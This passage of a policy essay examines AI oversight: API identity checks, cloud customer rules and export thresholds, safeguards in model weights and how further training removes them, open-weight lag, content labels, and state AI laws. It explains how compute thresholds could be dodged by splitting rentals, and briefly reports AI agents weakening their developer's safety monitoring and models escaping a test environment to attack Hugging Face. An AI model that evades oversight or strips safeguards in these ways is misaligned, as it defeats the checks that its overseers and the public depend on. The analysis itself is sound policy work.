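To use a model API, a customer has to open an account, and the provider can ask for identity documents or refuse people from certain countries. The customer then gets a secret key and sends it with every request. The provider's computers look up the key, check which models the account may use, and run the text through a screening program. If the model answers, a second program can check the answer. The computers log the exchange, and other software searches the logs for patterns that no single request would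 reveal. Staff can investigate suspicious accounts and close them.

Screening requests one at a time would produce many false alarms, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose customers send 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 come from people planning harm. A program that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 950 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged requests would be harmful. This is one reason to check customers' identities. A provider that knows its customer is a hospital's security team can answer questions it would refuse from an anonymous account.

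A cloud provider that rents out machines usually sees less, because customers run their own software on them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that it can still learn two useful things without reading a customer's code or data. One is the type of work, since training a large model puts a different load on the chips and the network than running a finished one. The other is the amount of computing:

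operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A customer who ran 10,000 of them at 40% of that speed would take about 293 days to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set for most models. The cloud provider knows the number of chips and the rental period from its bills, so it only has to estimate what share of the chips' maximum speed the customer used.

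The provider could not tell from such figures what data the customer used or whether the customer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues think customers may eventually be able to prove these things without revealing their data, but only after more research.

### What model companies have required

Model companies have tightened access several times since the start of 2025 by changing their terms. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before using some of its more advanced models through the API. In September 2025 Anthropic, which already refused customers in China, extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. OpenAI had started blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, but a ban based on location does not cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

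Both companies have also restricted cyber capabilities, which can help both defenders and attackers. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced an identity check for security professionals who wanted to use its models for sensitive work. In April Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations. One company may have influenced the other, or both may have been reacting to the same improvement in their models.

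These changes needed very few decisions, as Weinberg would have expected. Each company could apply them to all its API customers at once and withdraw them just as easily. A customer who dislikes an identity check can switch to a competitor, so a company that acts alone risks losing business without preventing the misuse.

### Customer identification as a legal duty

A law could make every provider carry out the same checks. The US government has been working on one for cloud services since 19 January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules. The department asked for comments in September 2021, and its Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft in January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

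The draft would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have to report any foreign customer who might be training a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. The Commerce Secretary could order them to restrict or close accounts for a foreign person with a record of malicious activity, or for a whole country where such activity was common. A provider could be exempt from the identity checks if it showed it had a good programme for deterring abuse.

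The comments from 2021 show that some providers knew little about their customers. They collected no standard set of information before opening an account, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Most commenters said that new requirements would be a burden. Some thought skilled hackers would evade identity checks anyway, and others thought foreign customers would move to foreign providers.

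Heim and colleagues make the best case for using cloud providers as intermediaries. Governments already require banks to check their customers and airlines to verify their passengers, and a cloud provider similarly stands between the regulator and the AI developer. They describe four roles for it: securing models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and cutting off those who break the rules. Unlike the draft, their proposal would also cover American developers of the most advanced models, who under Biden's order only had to report on themselves.

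The objection that criminals will evade the checks is much stronger for the draft's original purpose, stopping hackers, than for overseeing AI training. A hacker may need only one cheap server for a few days, and can open another account if the first one closes. A company training a very large model needs thousands of chips for months. Few customers are that large, so the provider can investigate each one thoroughly enough that a convincing fake passport would not be sufficient to pass.

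A large customer could instead divide its work among several providers to stay below a reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues reply that setting the threshold slightly above the computing used to train current models would make this difficult. If the threshold were 10^26 operations and the next generation needed 10^27, a developer would have to use more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few companies have enough chips to rent out on that scale. This reply works only while powerful models need far more computing than the threshold. If better methods let a developer train one with less, it would not need to split the work. Heim and colleagues accept that the threshold would need constant re-evaluation.

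Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the original basis for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks rested on Trump's own 2021 order. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, listed the draft as not yet final, based on a copy from March 2025. That was more than four years after the 2021 order. During that time, a model company could introduce an identity check as soon as its managers agreed on one.

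Commerce has since added customer checks to individual chip licences, as in its January 2026 rule on certain chips going to China. Applicants under that rule must also list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, according to the Federal Register. These duties cover only buyers who need such a licence, but Commerce can enforce them by refusing the licence.

### The rule on remote access

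Until November 2026, American export controls let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that from November 2023, a company headquartered in China needed a licence to receive advanced chips even at a site in another country. But it could still rent the same chips from a foreign company that owned them.

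The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would bring remote access under export controls, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Without waiting for the Senate, the Commerce Department filed a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. Commerce used a 2018 law to skip the usual notice and public comment, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, while the rule is in force.

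An institutional rule can therefore take effect as fast as a company's new terms of service once the government has decided to act, but reaching that decision took much longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although Commerce issued it. Days earlier, the Treasury secretary had criticised Commerce for being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China.

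The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they are going to a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to certain companies. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. The companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide each application on its merits. Commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, don't count.

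The duty to get a licence can also arise after the chips are sold. If a Thai operator imports 2,000 chips for local customers and decides a year later to rent most of them to a Chinese AI company, it needs a licence first. Morrison Foerster adds that this holds even if the operator took no part in the original export.

The 2024 draft on cloud customers defined "knowledge" broadly, to include awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer from wilful blindness, as Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains. Export regulations use the word in much the same way. If the Thai operator's customer is a new company in Singapore whose bills a Chinese firm pays and whose engineers all log in from Shenzhen, the operator can't avoid the rule by not asking who owns the company. If the owners have hidden all such signs,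 an operator that made proper enquiries probably hasn't broken the rule, even though the Chinese firm gets the chips.

This standard makes automated records more important. Once software has recorded a thousand logins from Shenzhen, the operator will struggle to claim ignorance. This may tempt operators to keep fewer logs, but deliberately avoiding the facts can also count as knowledge.

Data centres that already provided significant computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that needs new Nvidia chips every year or two, but less so to an operator that has all the chips it wants, unless the United States can also punish it in some other way.

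The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Like older export controls, this requirement depends on where the chips are going as well as on who will use them.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

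"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, multiply its speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 has a speed of about 989 at 16 bits, which gives about 15,800. (It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same.)

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them would reach the limit.

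At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. In three months they could perform about 2.3 × 10^24, which is enough to train a useful model, though a much smaller one than 10^26 would allow. The rule therefore leaves only a modest gap for a single site just below the threshold, but a customer may be able to use several such sites.

The limit applies to one data centre or to a group of "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that a network joins so that they can share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company wants to rent 1,500 H100s from one operator:

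| Arrangement | Computing power that counts | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 chips at one site | 23.7 million TPP | Yes |
| 500 chips at each of three linked sites | 23.7 million TPP | Yes |
| 500 chips at each of three separate sites | 7.9 million TPP at each site | No |

The customer gets the same number of chips each time, but its loss in the last case depends on the work. Chips training one large model must constantly exchange results, which is difficult between separate sites. A company can easily divide other jobs, such as answering users' questions, testing many small models or generating training data. BIS says it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, but splitting the work between sites hinders running them much less than training them.

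Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computers that serve these customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal caution, but it could produce many small sites that each stay below the limit. A customer could then connect them with its own software, perhaps without the operator noticing.

A customer could also split its rentals among unrelated operators. If five operators each rented it 700 H100s, it would have 3,500 in total, but each rental would be under the threshold and no operator would know about the other four. To detect this, the government would need every operator to report even customers below the threshold, and would have to recognise that five different names belonged to the same owner.

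### What providers and regulators each miss

Neither a provider nor a regulator has all the information needed to oversee a customer:

| Information | Cloud provider | Model provider | Export regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer is doing | Type and amount of computing | Every request and answer | What a licence application or report says |
| Who owns the customer | What the customer discloses, plus public records | The same | Also intelligence and documents it can demand |
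| What the customer does elsewhere | Nothing | Nothing | Possibly a good deal, if all providers report |

The obvious remedy is for providers to share more records with governments, but these may contain trade secrets, and foreign customers may not want the US government to have them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects most customers, but it leaves the provider to decide what is suspicious, and a customer that splits its work among many providers may never look suspicious to any of them. Heim and colleagues also warn that strict rules in one country could push customers towards countries with weaker rules, and that any lasting scheme would need international agreement.

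A provider can control only its own service. Someone whose account OpenAI closes can try another company, or download an open-weight model and run it on a rented server. The model's developer then sees none of the requests, and the cloud provider sees only that a customer is running some model. An identity check on a model API is therefore most useful when that model can do something that freely available ones can't.

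The method is also weaker when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Heim and colleagues point out that such a company has little reason to report itself. They suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers, which are institutional rules. Gujarat's pollution auditors had a similar conflict of interest while the plants they audited paid them.

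Even an honest provider may not notice that its monitoring has stopped working. A manager might relax a filter that annoys paying customers, or an engineer might turn off a log and forget to turn it on again. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. An outsider who sees only the provider's published policy would not learn of such changes.

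Outsiders can test some of these controls without seeing the provider's records. An auditor could open ordinary accounts and send forbidden requests at random times. If a filter were off 5% of the time and otherwise blocked every such request, 60 independent tests would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.95^60). This method would work for filters on customers' requests, but not for a company's monitoring of its own agents, which an auditor could test only from inside the company.

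## Safeguards and labels built into models

API screening doesn't reach a downloaded open-weight model, so any safeguard on such a model has to be in its weights. This makes the safeguard very easy to install, because every copy of the model contains it and the developer pays nothing extra per copy. But anyone who has a copy can also train it further, which can undo earlier training, including the safeguard.

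Controls built into model weights are weaker than those built into chips in one respect. Once someone strips a safeguard from a model, they can give the altered copy to anybody, whereas they would have to alter every chip separately to defeat the off-switches that Petrie proposes.

### Refusing, resisting and not knowing

Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Near the end of training, they show the model examples of such requests and reward it for declining them. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a little further training can make that knowledge available again.

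Refusals can also be patchy from the start. British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on simulated cyberattacks. According to NIST, the US standards agency, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. K3 was limited by its ability instead, reaching on average step 17 of a 32-step attack on a mock company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

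Some developers train a model to resist later changes. They imitate such changes during training and adjust the weights until the safeguard survives, or they scramble the model's internal processing of dangerous material, a method called circuit breaking. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people could consistently undo the existing methods with at most several hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment of the weights. Earlier tests of TAR, a well-known method, also found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

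A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The model then has no hidden knowledge to recover, and anyone who wants it to have that knowledge must find the material and train the model on it.

### An experiment in leaving things out

O'Brien and colleagues, who include staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. For some of them, the researchers first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon from the training data.

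Their filter had two stages. Software searched each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and kept the document if it found fewer than two. A small AI classifier then assessed the rest. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more terms, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training. In the final phase, the terms alone would have removed 9.4%, but the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, which reduced the share removed to 5%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

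The researchers then asked the models questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Multiple-choice tests of this kind can mislead, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model had to judge each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the ordinary version, circuit breaking worked slightly better than filtering. Neither method noticeably reduced the models' general knowledge.

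When the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, the models withstood 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Even harmless training on Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but it didn't affect the filtered models. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without meaning to.

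The result has limits, most of which O'Brien and colleagues point out themselves:

- Three hundred million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of what the models originally learned from, and a determined group could afford more. The researchers think suitable text would be harder to get than computing power. The questions and documents they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce.
- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in front of it, for instance through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but none of the defences held when the researchers combined this approach with further training.
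- The models were small by current standards, and the same team built and attacked the safeguards. Stronger attacks probably exist.
- Filtering seems to work for knowledge and not for behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to recognise abuse in order to avoid it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could filter its training data and then give trusted users a database of the removed material. This would combine a built-in mechanism with customer identification, but it can't work for open weights, because the developer doesn't know who is using them.

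### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot applied a related method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the state of the art. It released the model through its apps and API on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. During training, the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws had kept rising. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the text used midway through training and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised for rewards. Moonshot removed both from the released version's training but kept the general coding tasks.

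The company also trained a version without the cuts, which makes this an unusually informative case. Both versions took Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, with three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
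| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open-weight model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the score by 57 points, and filtering erased only about a sixth of that gain.

Extra attempts could make up for some of that loss. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would succeed on about 42% of attempts and the unfiltered one on about 54%. The released model would then need five attempts to do better than the unfiltered one did with three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so repeated attempts would help less, but somebody running the model on their own server can make as many as they can pay for.

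Filtering did much less here than in *Deep Ignorance*, and one likely reason is timing. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it began with K3's existing knowledge. The subject probably matters too. Facts about dangerous viruses appear in a small share of documents and are unnecessary for most of a model's work. Finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as repairing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. A more thorough filter would probably have made K3.1 Pro worse at programming.

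Even with the filter, the model was very good at ordinary programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Without the unfiltered version's score on that test, we can't tell how much less useful the filter made the model to honest users.

AISI has since tested the released model on simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. This test is better evidence of the model's abilities than Moonshot's own, and it confirms that the model still has a great deal of hacking ability despite the filter.

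*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) quotes Moonshot as wanting to avoid open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company said K3.1 Pro met this standard because closed models that had been public for at least three months were better at hacking. But the standard allows more capable open models as closed models improve, so it only delays the spread of a capability.

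Moonshot adopted the filter voluntarily, and it did not bind anybody else. A would-be hacker could instead download DeepSeek's model, which scored better by Moonshot's own figures.

### Three months behind

How long identity checks and API screening can hold back a capability depends on how soon an open-weight model catches up.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag between open-weight and closed models with a general index of model performance. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it increases daily until a better open-weight model appears.

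Other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. For hacking, AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. K3.1 Pro fits that range, because its weights came out about five months after Mythos 5. Most of the longer lag in hacking must have a cause other than Moonshot's filter, because AISI made its estimate before K3.1 Pro existed.

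These lags are measured against models that the public can use. A laboratory may have had an equally capable model in private for months before release, so the delay between a capability's first appearance and its arrival in open weights may be somewhat longer.

A control that covers only closed models therefore provides a delay of only a few months. How useful that is depends on what people do with the time. Suppose a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw, and its developer offers it only to verified security teams. A software company that needs 60 days to fix its product and send the fix to customers would finish just before a 64-day lag ended, but a hospital that updates its machines twice a year would not. A few months' delay is much less useful against a danger that nobody can fix, such as knowledge of how to make a weapon.

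Controls on closed models may also affect how long open-weight models lag behind them. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of using the best answers of Anthropic's Fable as training data for K3, a practice developers call distillation, according to The Decoder. If Kratsios is right, an API that detected and blocked such customers would slow open-weight models as well as protect the closed one. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. If it did, better enforcement of those controls might also have slowed open-weight models.

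### The argument that restriction backfires

A government could try to close the gap by stopping developers from publishing the weights of powerful models. The US export control on weights, since withdrawn, applied only to closed ones. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that preventing publication could make the world less safe.

Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and that 30 of those offer GPUs, while the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. Most countries can't train an advanced model, but they can download one, adapt it to their own languages and laws, and run it without sending their citizens' data abroad. If they lose that option and get nothing in return, Gomes expects them to turn to smuggled chips, unofficial tools and providers in countries with weaker rules. Regulators would then see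 less of how people use AI than they do now.

Gomes adds that a ban would not achieve its aim, because some companies let customers train closed models further through an API, and researchers have used that service to weaken a closed model's safeguards. Gomes would instead put the controls in the chips, for instance with the flexible hardware guarantees described earlier. An international body would oversee them, with roughly the role for AI that the International Atomic Energy Agency has for nuclear material.

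The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites an alleged $160 million chip-smuggling network and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The smuggling shows that people evade export controls on chips, which nobody disputes. The survey covered public AI tools that employers had banned, so it is weak evidence of what governments or companies would do if they couldn't download weights.

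The comparison also leaves out that when customers adapt a closed model, its provider can inspect their training data, test the result and shut it down. Nobody can do this with a downloaded copy, and AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible", according to The Decoder.

The best reply to Gomes rests on that irreversibility. Even a temporary restriction can be useful, because a developer can release private weights later but can't make public weights private again. AISI treats the lag as advance notice of what will soon be available without a closed developer's protections. A longer lag is better if defenders use the notice well. Gomes's argument also applies only to restriction "without governed alternatives", and a government could pair a delay with cheap, supervised access for the countries that would lose out.

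However, Raschka's figures strongly support one of Gomes's points, that no country can do this alone. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in early December. If the United States had banned American companies from publishing weights, K3.1 Pro would still have been available and the overall lag would still have been 93 days. If China alone had imposed such a ban, the lag would have roughly doubled, assuming no third country had a better model than Ergo. A restriction would need the support of both governments to have much effect.

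Gomes's alternative has its own difficulties. Nobody had built the flexible hardware guarantees when Ansari reviewed them. As Gomes stresses, people can also now run smaller open-weight models on ordinary computers. A control in data-centre chips would not reach those computers, but it could cover the training of the most capable models.

### Labels on pictures, sound and text

Developers also build in labels that identify AI-made content. Like safeguards, these labels have to be hard for whoever holds the model to remove, but they also have to stay intact when other people handle the picture afterwards.

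One kind of label is the invisible watermark. Google's SynthID slightly changes an image, video or sound recording, or a model's choice of words, in ways that a detector can pick up but people don't notice. The other main kind is a signed record that travels with the file. A coalition called C2PA, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the standard for these records. The record lists the program or camera that made the file and any later edits, and a digital signature shows whether anybody has changed it. This resembles a chip's attestation, except that the record can be separated from the file. A website that compresses a photograph may discard the record along with other hidden data, but a watermark usually survives because it is part of the picture.

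Neither kind prevents misuse. Gomes observes that both make AI output less anonymous, but that skilled attackers can often get around them. The provider's software commonly adds the mark when it produces the output, so someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can skip that step.

The largest companies label AI-generated content on a huge scale. Google announced in November 2025 that SynthID had marked more than 20 billion items, and OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft attach C2PA records to images from their generators. Smaller companies have done less. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only 38% had adequate machine-readable marks and 18% visibly labelled deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes of people, places or events.

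A label helps viewers only if the platform keeps it and shows it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look. In a larger audit the same year, reporters at Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on several large platforms, which correctly labelled about 30% of them.

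At that rate, a viewer can infer little from a missing label. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 pictures on a site are AI-made and the site labels 60 of them. Of the 940 unlabelled pictures, 140 (15%) are AI-made, which is not much below the 20% for all pictures on the site. Partial labelling might even do harm if people come to trust anything unlabelled.

In terms of the four stages, the big generators have installed labels and use them constantly, but the platforms often stop the labels from having any effect. As with the nurses' time clocks in Rajasthan, the people who control the next step have little reason to cooperate. A platform that labels AI content may make its feed less attractive, and it gains little if its competitors don't do the same.

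### What the law requires of labels

The EU and California have both made labelling a legal requirement, the EU in Article 50 of its AI Act and California in its AI Transparency Act of 2024, which the state amended in October 2025.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must mark content | Providers of AI systems that generate it | Providers of generators with over a million monthly users |
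| What they must mark | Images, video, sound and text | Images, video and sound |
| Visible labels | Users of AI systems must disclose deepfakes and some texts on public matters | Providers must offer users a visible label as an option |
| Detection | Marks must be detectable | Providers must offer a free detection tool |
| Platforms | No duty in Article 50 | Large platforms must detect and show provenance data and must not knowingly remove it |
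| Start for generators | 2 August 2026, with a later date of 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 |
| Later stages | – | Large platforms from 1 January 2027, makers of cameras and recorders from 1 January 2028 |

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the EU's December date in May 2026. California postponed the start of the duty by seven months from January 2026.

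The EU law covers more kinds of content and has no minimum number of users, so it should do more to get marks installed. California's law addresses what the audits found more directly, because it requires platforms to keep the marks and show them. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks and lists marking deepfakes as one way to do so, but it leaves more discretion to platforms and their regulators than California's law does.

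Repeating Indicator's audit after California's platform duty begins would be a cheap way to test whether the duty works. If platforms labelled 30% of a few hundred test posts before the duty and 80% afterwards, chance could not explain the difference. Comparing how the same platforms label posts for users outside California would help show whether the law caused the increase, unless the companies changed their systems everywhere at once.

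California's rules also cover models that a provider licenses to others. The contract must require the licensee to keep the model's ability to add hidden marks, and a provider that learns a licensee has removed it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The provider can then cut off access if the model runs behind an API. But a former licensee that downloaded the weights still has a working copy, and the provider or the state would have to go to court to stop its use.

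## How institutional oversight of AI spread over the same period

California's labelling law covers what AI models produce. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, is a separate California law that regulates the companies building the most capable models. It was the first of three such state laws.

### Three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and reduce serious risks. They must also report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days.

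Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain the reasoning. AI changes so fast that an early law may fix bad policies in place, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore relies on the companies' expertise but lets officials check their claims, and the evidence this produces should improve later laws. (One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, which has to comply with SB 53.)

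New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act will give developers with over $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The Illinois law, SB 315, is the first to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

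The three laws cover largely the same companies, so coverage has grown less than the number of laws. Counting states also understates the change in Illinois, where audits add a check that California's law lacks.

### SB 53 in its first year

In May 2026, OpenAI published its framework under California's SB 53, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released three models between June and September without publishing risk tiers for any of them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times.

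OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It assessed the models under an older internal framework and rated the newest, GPT-6 Astra, at the highest risk level for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project says that framework doesn't cover loss of control.

A campaign group made the allegation, but anyone can check that the tiers are missing, because the law required OpenAI to publish its promise. A weakness of the law is that companies write their own frameworks and face fines of up to $1 million for each breach, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

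In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A law, like a program, can therefore miss a case that lawmakers didn't foresee.

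In November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the state set minimum standards itself, make independent testing compulsory and require companies to report more incidents. Under these proposals, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. The shutdown power would depend partly on technology, because companies would first have to develop a verified way to shut down their models.

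These are still recommendations, but Newsom has signed two related bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays the verifiers and auditors will matter a great deal.

Industry influenced SB 53 much as it seems to have influenced the Chip Security Act. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology companies' lobbying then also weakened SB 53, at the expense of safety and liability provisions. Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the range of employees the law protects if they report dangers.

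### Scores for voluntary promises

Before these laws, American oversight of such companies relied mainly on promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The paper divided the commitments into specific criteria and gave credit only for what a company had disclosed publicly.

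OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company may score zero because it protects its weights badly, or because it protects them well but withholds the details to avoid helping thieves. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct. Someone independent would have to inspect the company's security to find out which explanation is right.

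### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack emerged, Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that evaluators would have "employee-like access" at his company too.

After about a month, Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees use Anthropic's offices and equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can redact some sensitive information but cannot veto the employees' conclusions.

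METR had worked under weaker terms before. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and decided what non-public information METR could disclose. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it didn't remove anything.

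On 5 November, METR published its first findings from the deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR was able to publish this disagreement, which is good evidence of its independence. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Deeper access gave METR a better basis for its conclusions, but readers could check less of the evidence. By contrast, anyone with the public key can verify a chip's signed reply, but the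 reply proves much less.

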